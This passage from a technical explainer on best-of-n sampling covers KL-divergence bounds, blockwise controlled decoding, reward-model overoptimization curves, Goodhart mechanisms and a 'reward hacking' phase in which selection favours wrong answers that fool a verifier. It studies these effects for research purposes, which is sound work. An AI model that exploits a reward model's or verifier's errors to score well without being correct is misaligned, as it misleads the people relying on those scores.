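| 5% | 56.0% | 1.01 | 1.84 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 0.27 | 1.84 |

The formula is too high at every pass rate, but for different reasons at the high and low ends of the table. When half of the model's responses already pass, the policy can't move far. When passing is rare, most sets of 16 contain no passing response, so the system usually returns a random failure and the policy hardly changes. With 16 draws, the KL divergence peaks at about 1.5 nats, at a pass rate near 15%.

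When several responses pass, the KL divergence depends on the tie-breaking rule. Returning the first passing response gives the same distribution as choosing randomly among the passing ones. Returning the shortest passing response is a further round of selection, which adds to the KL divergence.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, study models that train on passing solutions to math problems. They use the data processing inequality to show that any policy that raises its pass rate from p to q must have a KL divergence at least as large as this same expression. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking meets that minimum exactly.

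Rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until a response passes, has a KL divergence of log(1/p), the ceiling for best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues found a way to estimate this KL divergence by counting draws, without any probabilities from the model. If the first pass comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), which is zero when M = 1, equals the KL divergence on average.

All of these expressions treat the checker's verdict as the reward, even when it is wrong. Rao and colleagues had people recheck solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. On problems where two attempts had been enough to get one pass and one fail, 28% of the passing solutions were wrong. On problems that took five to eight attempts, 49% were wrong. The pass rate p therefore counts wrong solutions as passes, and the KL divergence is the same as if they were right.

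### What this does to published plots

If a plot of reward or win rate against KL divergence uses the standard formula for best-of-n, each best-of-n point is at or to the right of its true position. The curve therefore understates the reward that best-of-n gets per nat. Beirami and colleagues call such published curves conservative, since the true curve can't be worse. For the fair coin, best-of-10 has a win rate of almost exactly 0.75 at a true KL divergence of 0.685 nats, but the formula would place it at 1.40 nats.

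The size of the shift depends on the task. By the rough condition above, the formula is safe to use even for the 60,000 draws in Gao and colleagues' largest experiment if the winning responses have probabilities far below 1 in 60,000. Free text of a paragraph or so should easily meet this condition, but a plot for one-word answers or multiple-choice questions could be badly wrong at n = 16. Overstating the KL divergence also biases comparisons with reinforcement learning against best-of-n.

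A plot that also used the ideal value n/(n+1) for its win rates would err in the other direction, because that value is also an upper bound and pushes the curve upward. The error in the win rate is much less serious because it is about ε/2 for large n, where ε is again the probability of the top response, and never exceeds one half, whereas the error in the KL divergence is unbounded.

### Selecting block by block

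*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) applies best-of-n to blocks of a response instead of the whole. The language model generates n continuations of a fixed length, perhaps 32 tokens, and a scorer that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished response picks one. The system appends it and repeats the process until the response ends. Users can start reading after the first block, whereas ordinary best-of-n must finish all n responses before returning one.

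Each block is a small round of best-of-n, so the standard formula bounds its KL divergence, and the bounds add up. With blocks of B tokens and a response of length |y|, Beirami and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_B^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil\frac{|y|}{B}\right\rceil\right]\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right),$$

where the average is over responses from the blockwise policy and the half-brackets round up to a whole number of blocks. Unlike the formula for whole responses, this one depends on length. The KL divergence can also grow quickly for a small n, because choosing the best of n at every block amounts to searching a number of complete responses that grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

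In an experiment that rewarded longer responses, Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection with n = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as ordinary best-of-50. The standard formula gives 0.96 nats per block at n = 6 and 2.93 nats for best-of-50, so the two match at about three blocks. Both plotted KL values are upper bounds, but the blockwise one is probably looser, because a short block has far fewer plausible versions than a full response and several of the n continuations may well be identical.

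The same problem complicates the finding that smaller blocks gave a worse win rate for a given KL divergence. With smaller blocks, the sum has more terms, and each term may overstate its true value by more. Some of the apparent penalty could therefore come from the bound rather than the method.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies blockwise selection to several objectives at once. With 16-token blocks, it reports upper bounds on the KL divergence of 2.87 nats for n = 2 and 27.73 nats for n = 16, which implies about 15 blocks per response. Ordinary best-of-n would need about three trillion draws for the standard formula to give 27.73 nats. The paper lists these upper bounds in the same table as KL divergences estimated from 16 sampled responses per prompt for methods that don't work in blocks, so the comparison is biased against blockwise selection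 by an unknown amount.

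## How true quality rises and then falls as n grows

Once n is converted to a KL budget in nats, an experimenter can plot gold reward against it and look for the point where more selection stops helping. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, when overoptimization was a familiar problem that nobody had measured carefully. According to an OpenAI post from the same year, best-of-n suits such a study because it performs reliably and is easy to analyze mathematically, and even best-of-4 gave a significant boost to human preferences.

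### The experiment

The prompts came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The reference policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The 6-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human labelers, always labeling the response with the higher gold score in each pair as better. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team also trained two smaller ones but dropped them because they did little better than chance. The team shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

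They didn't need fresh samples for each n. An estimator from the WebGPT project takes one batch of N responses and averages the result of best-of-n over every subset of size n. Sort the batch by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. The response in position k wins in every subset that contains it and n − 1 of the responses below it, so the estimated gold reward is

$$\hat R_n = \sum_{k=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r_{\text{gold}}(y_k).$$

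Applying this to the four made-up summaries from the first section gives an average true quality of 0.40 for n = 1, 0.62 for n = 2, 0.60 for n = 3 and 0.50 for n = 4. The average proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.45 to 1.10.

In the real experiment, the gold reward followed the same pattern when averaged over many prompts. Gao and colleagues fitted it with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

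The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy reward model. (Reinforcement learning needed a different curve, with log d in place of the second d.)

The researchers found this form by trying out functions on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 responses per prompt, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new gold rewards well. This is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data. However, the test extended the range of d only from 2.4 to 3.2, or 30%, which is much less than the increase in n suggests.

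The law can't hold for every n, because its fitted curve keeps falling as n grows. For each prompt, best-of-n eventually settles on the one response with the highest proxy reward, so the actual gold reward levels off at that response's gold score.

The trend also disappears on single prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 draws (gold score 0.48). From 100 draws it picked a description of a tornado (−0.34), and from 30,000 an answer about potholes (0.55). The gold reward model is also learned and makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole answer above the sponge.

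### Finding the peak

The slope of the law is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d², the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak.

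Suppose the peak is at 3 nats. By the standard formula, this is n of about 54, and the gain disappears at 12 nats, or about 440,000 draws. Dividing the law by its peak value removes α and β, so the share of the maximum gain depends only on the ratio of the two KL divergences:

$$\frac{R}{R(d^*)} = 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{D^*}} - \frac{D}{D^*}.$$

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the maximum gain, peak at 3 nats |
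|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 71% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 95% |
| 54 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 84% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 32% |
| 440,000 | 12.0 | 0% |

The peak is broad, so a developer who stops at 16 draws instead of 54 loses only 5% of the gain and saves 70% of the compute. Going well past the peak wastes compute long before it does much harm to quality. The proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in training runs, which look healthy because the training reward climbs even as other evaluations peak and then decline.

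### Reward model size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues held the reference policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed and found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β. If β halves and α stays the same, the peak's height doubles and its KL divergence quadruples, which would move a peak at 54 draws to about 440,000 draws.

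The proxy's accuracy also depends on the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Extra passes over the same data didn't help. Guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655.

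The researchers also compared reference policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better responses and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. So the reward model seems to matter much more than the policy for how far selection can go before true quality falls, although the researchers compared only two policy sizes.

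### Why the proxy reward keeps rising

The rising half of the curve comes from a fact about the largest of many random numbers. Suppose a reward model's scores for one prompt follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average proxy reward of best-of-n is then the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws, which we can call mₙ. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the bound

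$$m_n \le \sqrt{2\log n}.$$

A short proof bounds the average of exp(s × maximum) for s > 0. This average is at least exp(s mₙ), because the exponential function is convex, and at most the sum of the averages of exp(s × score) over the n draws, which is n exp(s²/2). Taking logarithms gives mₙ ≤ (log n)/s + s/2. The right side is smallest at s = √(2 log n), which gives mₙ ≤ √(2 log n). The draws don't have to be independent.

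The bound grows at the right rate but is noticeably too high at ordinary values of n. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) lists the average gap between the largest and smallest of n Gaussian draws, and by symmetry mₙ is half that gap. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation mₙ ≈ (0.2069 log log n + 0.942)⁴.

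| n | Expected maximum mₙ | √(2 log n) | √2 · d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 4.28 | 4.69 | 4.47 |

The last column shows why d is a natural scale. Moving a Gaussian's mean up by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so m = √2 · d. Best-of-n also changes the shape of the distribution, but its average score stays close to √2 · d, so the proxy reward should be nearly proportional to d.

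Gao and colleagues saw roughly this, but their proxy rewards bent slightly downward, so a straight line didn't fit them well. In the Gaussian case the curve bends slightly upward, because the ratio of mₙ to d rises from 1.28 at n = 2 to 1.35 at n = 60,000. Scores with a thinner upper tail than a Gaussian would bend the curve down.

### Independent Gaussian error doesn't turn the curve down

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy adds independent noise Z to the gold reward X. If both are Gaussian with mean zero, a response with proxy reward s has an average gold reward of

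$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of τ, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √(1+τ²). Best-of-n then gets an average proxy reward of mₙ√(1+τ²) and an average gold reward of

$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}.$$

With τ = 1, best-of-100 has a proxy reward of 3.55 and a gold reward of 1.77. Selecting with a perfect reward model would give a gold reward of 2.51, so the noise reduces the gain by 29%. This reduction is the same at every n, and the gold reward never falls as n grows.

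Researchers call this loss regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues link it to α. The proxy reward rises faster with d than the linear part of the gold reward does, and they attribute the difference in slope to noise. The downturn, which β describes, must have another cause.

### Three ways to get a downturn

True quality may fall because a few of the reward model's errors are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyzes selection that keeps every response above a score threshold, which is close to best-of-n because best-of-n roughly picks from the top 1/n. It assumes the error is independent of the gold reward. If the error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the paper proves that the average gold reward returns to the reference policy's average as the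 threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary response. If the error's tail is thin enough and the gold reward has no ceiling, the average gold reward instead grows without limit.

Suppose the gold reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exact except that it adds 10 to one response in a thousand, chosen at random. The average gold reward of best-of-n is 1.5 at n = 10 and 2.3 at n = 100, but it falls to 1.4 at n = 1,000, where most batches contain an overrated response. It recovers slightly to 1.5 at n = 10,000, because the system can then choose the best of about ten overrated responses. If the errors were heavy-tailed, larger errors would keep appearing as n grew, and the gold reward would not recover.

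This may not be what happened in the 2022 experiment. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also found that the scores the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately Gaussian. It attributes the downturn to dependence between error and quality, although it allows that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an Alignment Forum post that analyzes the same model, also calls independence implausible, since the usual worry is that the proxy behaves differently in different domains.

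A reward model can also fail on responses outside the range it was trained on, which is called extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of the downturn. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as length increases. Best-of-n then selects answers longer than any in training, where extra length no longer helps. This explanation would fit with β shrinking as proxies get larger, since larger models may be more robust on unusual inputs, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

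The third possibility is that the reward model is simply less certain about some kinds of response than others. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* has a neat example. The gold reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses with a gold reward below −1 or above 1, but for the mediocre ones in between it adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every quality level and has a thin tail. Yet the average gold reward is 0.74 among responses scoring above 1, and only 0.34 among those scoring above 3. Mediocre responses with lucky scores have crowded out the good ones. (The footnote gives the limit as zero. By our calculation it is 1, because extreme thresholds favor the best of the mediocre responses, but the fall in between is real.)

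### Correct and incorrect answers compete for the top score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) bases its account of best-of-n scaling on this kind of uneven error. It covers problems such as math and programming, where a response can be checked as either correct or incorrect.

Let p be the probability that one response is correct. Among n responses, about np are correct and n(1−p) are incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest score among the correct ones beats the highest among the incorrect ones. If both groups have Gaussian scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the two top scores are roughly

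$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

When n is small, the mean scores of the correct and incorrect responses matter most. When n is large, spread matters more, and the top-scoring response usually comes from the group with the larger spread, even if that group's mean is lower. If the two groups have identical score distributions, every response is equally likely to score highest, so accuracy stays at p, the fraction of responses that are correct, for any n.

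The first step, from n = 1 to n = 2, depends on pairwise accuracy. Let q be the probability that a correct response outscores an incorrect one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both responses are correct, or if exactly one is and it scores higher, so its accuracy is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

This is above p exactly when q is above one half, which for Gaussian scores means μ_c > μ_w. Combining the first step with the limit gives four phases.

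| Phase | Gaussian condition | n = 1 to n = 2 | Accuracy as n → ∞ | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iA | μ_c > μ_w, σ_c > σ_w | rises | 1 | keeps improving |
| iB | μ_c < μ_w, σ_c > σ_w | falls | 1 | falls, then recovers |
| iiA | μ_c > μ_w, σ_c < σ_w | rises | 0 | rises, then falls |
| iiB | μ_c < μ_w, σ_c < σ_w | falls | 0 | keeps getting worse |

Yano and colleagues call phase iiA reward hacking. In this phase the gold reward rises and then falls as n grows, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, but its limit is lower than with no selection. With independent heavy-tailed error, the gold reward only falls back to where it started.

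The general theorem uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many draws. It compares only the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers, and it doesn't require those scores to be Gaussian. In this account, even heavy-tailed scores are harmless if the correct answers have the heavier tail.

### The turnover point

Setting the two approximate top scores equal and solving for n gives

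$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the n at which incorrect answers catch up with correct ones, not as the exact best n. In their simulations, though, it was close to the n where true quality peaked.

We can check this by calculating one case directly. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the scores of incorrect responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The formula gives n* of about 7.

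| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 61% | 65% | 65% | 61% | 50% | 21% |

Accuracy peaks at around n = 5 or 6, close to n*, but the incorrect answers don't catch up with the correct ones until n = 64. The formula predicts this crossing too early because √(2 log n) overstates the maximum at small n. The error is useful here because it puts n* near the peak, where a developer wants to stop.

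The formula is also very sensitive to the spreads. The paper reports the mean and variance of scores for several reward models. Using its figures for the reward model RAMO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, n* is about 22. Using its figures for Skywork's Llama-based reward model on MATH, a dataset of harder problems, n* is more than 10³⁰ because the two variances are nearly equal (42 and 48).

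### How fast accuracy approaches 100%

With a perfect checker, best-of-n fails only if every response is wrong, which happens with probability (1−p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, about seven more draws halve the failure rate, however low it already is. An imperfect reward model is far slower, even in the favorable phases. For Gaussian scores with σ_c > σ_w, an appendix in the paper shows that the failure rate shrinks like

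$$n^{-\left((\sigma_c/\sigma_w)^2-1\right)},$$

times factors that change more slowly than any power of n. (The main text derives a slightly different exponent, 2(σ_c/σ_w − 1), from the extreme-value approximation, which converges slowly for Gaussians.) If the spread of correct answers is 1.2 times that of incorrect ones, the exponent is 0.44, and ignoring the slower factors, each halving of the failure rate takes about five times as many draws. When the spreads are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of n.

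The paper derives similar power laws for heavy-tailed scores and for scores with a shared maximum. So a high chance that at least one response in the batch is correct is weak evidence of how often a reward model will find it.

### Stopping when the tails are in tension

A developer doesn't know which responses are correct, so they can't calculate n* directly. Yano and colleagues propose an estimate that uses only the scores. After each batch of draws, the system fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores for that prompt. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. It stops if all three of these hold:

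- it has drawn at least 32 responses,
- the lower-mean component has the larger spread, and
- the estimated n* is no larger than the number of responses drawn so far.

It then returns the highest-scoring response so far. The minimum of 32 is there because the extreme-value approximation is unreliable for small samples.

The rule assumes that the higher-mean component represents the correct answers. According to the true labels, correct answers had the higher mean in 89% of cases. Stopping is harmful when accuracy would have dipped and then recovered, and the conditions for this held in only 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 reduced this to 0.4%, but it also reduced the share of cases in which the rule allows stopping from 71% to 57%.

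### Tests on real reward models

The main experiment used an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from math, formal proof and programming benchmarks. Six open reward models scored the responses, and the researchers simulated best-of-n by repeatedly sampling n of the 10,000.

Correct answers had higher average scores in every tabulated setting, and incorrect answers usually had the larger variance. Accuracy didn't collapse at large n, even though the Gaussian condition for reward hacking held in 71% of cases. With the smallest Skywork model, overall accuracy rose steadily from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192.

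For many problems the turnover may lie beyond 8,192 draws. Another likely reason is that variance is a poor guide to the upper tail. On the GSM8K responses, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed to the left for all six reward models, so much of their extra variance came from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. A Gaussian also often fit the scores poorly. In one test on MATH problems, the four Skywork models' scores for incorrect answers passed a standard check for a Gaussian shape on 9% to 45% of problems, depending on the model. A skewed Gaussian passed on 41% to 67%.

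The table shows the stopping rule at a planned budget of 8,192 draws. The hacking cases are those where accuracy got worse with more draws.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all cases: full budget → early stopping | Accuracy, hacking cases: full budget → early stopping | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% → 37.3% | 3.7% → 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% → 37.6% | 17.9% → 20.0% | 21.0% |
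| Skywork 8B | 39.5% → 39.4% | 4.9% → 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% → 35.0% | 5.7% → 11.6% | 32.0% |

The stopping rule's reduction in compute is more convincing than its gains in accuracy. Any rule that sometimes stops early would help on cases picked because accuracy fell, and this one recovers only part of the loss. With the smallest Skywork model, best-of-32 gets 15.8% on the hacking cases, twice the stopping rule's accuracy. The steep fall at the largest n is also partly an effect of the setup, because a sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 will usually include the pool's top-scoring response.

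Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the stopping rule needs scores that separate into two groups, and that it can fail when the scores are far from Gaussian or when incorrect answers score higher on average. They leave open-ended tasks to future work. Gao and colleagues' prompts were mostly open-ended, so it isn't clear whether competing tails caused the downturn in their curves.

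## How n is chosen

Developers have reason to limit n because each extra sample takes compute and because, beyond some point, selecting from more samples lowers true quality. Published values of n mostly reflect compute limits, and where researchers measured the point at which quality starts to fall, they used a smaller n.

### Published values

Stiennon and colleagues used 2,048 draws to test scoring methods, but in their final comparisons each model wrote one summary per post. The 2,048 figure is not a guide to how many draws a product should use.

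Nakano and colleagues chose n to use compute efficiently, since extra compute could go toward a bigger model or more answers from the same one. They scored combinations of model size and n with a separate 175-billion-parameter reward model and looked for the best score at each level of compute. They chose best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for one with 13 billion and best-of-64 for one with 175 billion. They found that some best-of-n selection was generally an efficient use of compute, but a lot of it was not.

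A rough calculation shows why the balance between sampling more answers and using a larger model could fall near n = 64. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.75 points on the reward scale. If the gain grows like the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws, going from 32 to 64 answers contributed about 0.09 points of that gap. Doubling the number of parameters in the answering model also added roughly 0.09 points. Both changes roughly double the compute, so neither was clearly the better use of it at n = 64.

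Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems they created. Their reward model was a verifier, a language model trained to predict whether a solution is correct. To train it, they fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each one, and labeled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions for each problem, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

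"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" uses n = 100 because it gave most of the benefit with modest compute. In tests that extended to much larger n, accuracy rose until n reached 400 and then fell. The paper suggests that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. The training data may have contributed, since the verifier was trained on 100 ordinary solutions per problem, and the highest-scoring solution in a much larger set is not ordinary.

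| System | n | KL divergence by the standard formula (nats) | Reason for n |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 760 million parameters | 4 | 0.64 | compute |
| WebGPT, 13 billion | 16 | 1.84 | compute |
| WebGPT, 175 billion | 64 | 3.17 | compute |
| Math verifier, 6 billion | 100 | 3.62 | compute |
| Math verifier, 6 billion | 400 | 4.99 | highest measured accuracy |

Stopping at 100 draws instead of 400 probably lost little accuracy. If accuracy followed the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold rewards, with its peak at 400 draws, best-of-100 would get about 98% of the maximum gain.

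To use a large n without relying on a single winner, Cobbe and colleagues also had the highest-scoring solutions vote, returning the most common final answer. Letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 solutions, while about 30 voters worked best with 3,200.

The right n also depends on how the reference policy was trained. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" reports that as the generator was fine-tuned for longer, its accuracy on a single attempt generally kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct peaked within a few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. The model had become overconfident, so its attempts covered fewer approaches. The paper therefore uses a generator trained for only two passes.

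Compute limits n differently when the selected responses become training data. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023, using best-of-n outputs to fine-tune the model. The developer then generates n responses per prompt during training, and the deployed model generates only one.

Recent studies of overoptimization use far larger values of n. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, and Yano and colleagues (2026) went up to 8,192, though neither team recommended that value. Both reused a fixed pool of responses for every n, which makes a large n practical in an experiment.

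### Finding the peak with one pool of responses

To find the n with the highest gold reward, an experimenter needs the average gold reward at many values of n. Nakano and colleagues devised a pool estimator that gives all of these averages from one pool of N responses per prompt, and Gao and colleagues used it for their curves.

The estimate has no bias, because every subset it averages over is itself a fair set of n independent draws. The binomial coefficients in its formula are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic when the pool holds thousands of responses, but the weights are easy to compute one at a time. With the responses sorted by proxy reward, the highest in position N,

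$$W_N = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad W_{k-1} = W_k\,\frac{k-n}{k-1}.$$

Here is a made-up pool of eight responses to one prompt.

| Position by proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Weight at n = 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Weight at n = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

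The weighted sum of the gold rewards is 0.13 at n = 1, 0.36 at n = 2, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 4 and −0.20 at n = 8, so the estimated peak is at n = 3.

This estimate depends heavily on the top response. If its gold reward were 0.7 instead of −0.2, the peak would move to n = 5 and double in height to 0.74. In general, the top response has a weight of n/N, and the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 2N/n − 1 responses, which is 19 responses when n is a tenth of the pool, three when n is half of it, and one when n equals N. An experimenter therefore needs a pool several times larger than the largest n they want to test, and enough prompts to average out the remaining noise.

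The experimenter also needs a gold reward. Nakano and colleagues used a separate reward model trained on different comparisons. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected it to be too optimistic at large enough n, since selection would eventually exploit its errors too. Two models trained on similar data probably share some errors, and best-of-n favors responses that both overrate, so the n at which the gold reward peaks is likely to be too large.

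Picking the highest point of a noisy curve also overstates its height. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing n on one set of prompts and measuring the gain on another. Because the curve is so flat near its peak, the smallest n whose gold reward is within measurement error of the maximum is a sensible choice.

### How the amount of preference data limits the budget

A sweep over n finds the peak for one reward model, so the developer has to repeat it after collecting more comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no simple rule for how it changed their curves. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule that relates the useful KL budget to the number of comparisons.

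Their theory starts from a large stock of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. People compare M pairs of responses without knowing the rewards or which responses later prompts will call for. An optimized policy can use these comparisons to pick a suitable response, but its KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores rewards can be at most K. Let Δ be its gain, the average gold reward of its choices minus μ. Then

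$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds Δ by K and by M separately. The bound from K uses a standard inequality that holds for any two distributions P and Q and any function f:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Let P describe the choices of the optimized policy and Q those of the reference policy, and let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The reference policy ignores rewards, so under Q the reward R is just a Gaussian draw, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

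$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the bound from M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ and choosing it gains nothing on average. The policy's gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the largest value of R − μ among the suitable responses that people compared, or zero if that is larger. On average there are at most 2pM such responses. Adding up their contributions gives

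$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

This has the same form as the earlier bound on the maximum of n Gaussian scores, with 1 + 2pM in place of n. The same last steps give σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), which completes the proof.

The argument applies to every policy that learns about rewards only through the M comparisons, however the reward model is trained and even if there isn't one. Once the KL budget K reaches log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further can't raise the upper bound on the gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log M. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so their recommendation makes n proportional to M.

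They also show that a policy can come fairly close to the bound. The policy starts with about √(2M) responses, ranked by comparing every pair once. For a new prompt, it draws about e^K of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-n sampling without replacement, and its KL divergence is at most K. Its gain is at least a constant times σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}. With noisy labels, the same result holds with a constant that depends on the amount of noise.

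The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √2 for very large M, but they can be much further apart at realistic sizes. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the upper bound stops growing at 7.6 nats (n ≈ 5,400) and the lower bound at 1.5 nats (n ≈ 11). The value of p is also unknown for real systems. The theory is more useful for describing how the budget should grow than for choosing a specific value, but the bounds also disagree about growth, since n grows in proportion to M under one and √M under the other.

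In the theory, optimizing the proxy harder also never lowers the gold reward. The proxy reward is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy and gold rewards are equal. Going over budget therefore only wastes KL divergence. Real reward models aren't calibrated this well, which is presumably why the gold reward falls when policies are optimized too hard against them.

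### Testing the budget on real reward models

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the source of gold rewards, and trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated responses to 1,000 training prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt contributed 300 separate pairs of responses. The team varied the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts.

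They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used the pool estimator to compute the gold reward for n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For each of ten values of M, they recorded the highest gold reward on the curve. They fitted these peaks with a + b·f(M) for four choices of f.

| f(M) | R², 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, exact labels |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
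| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

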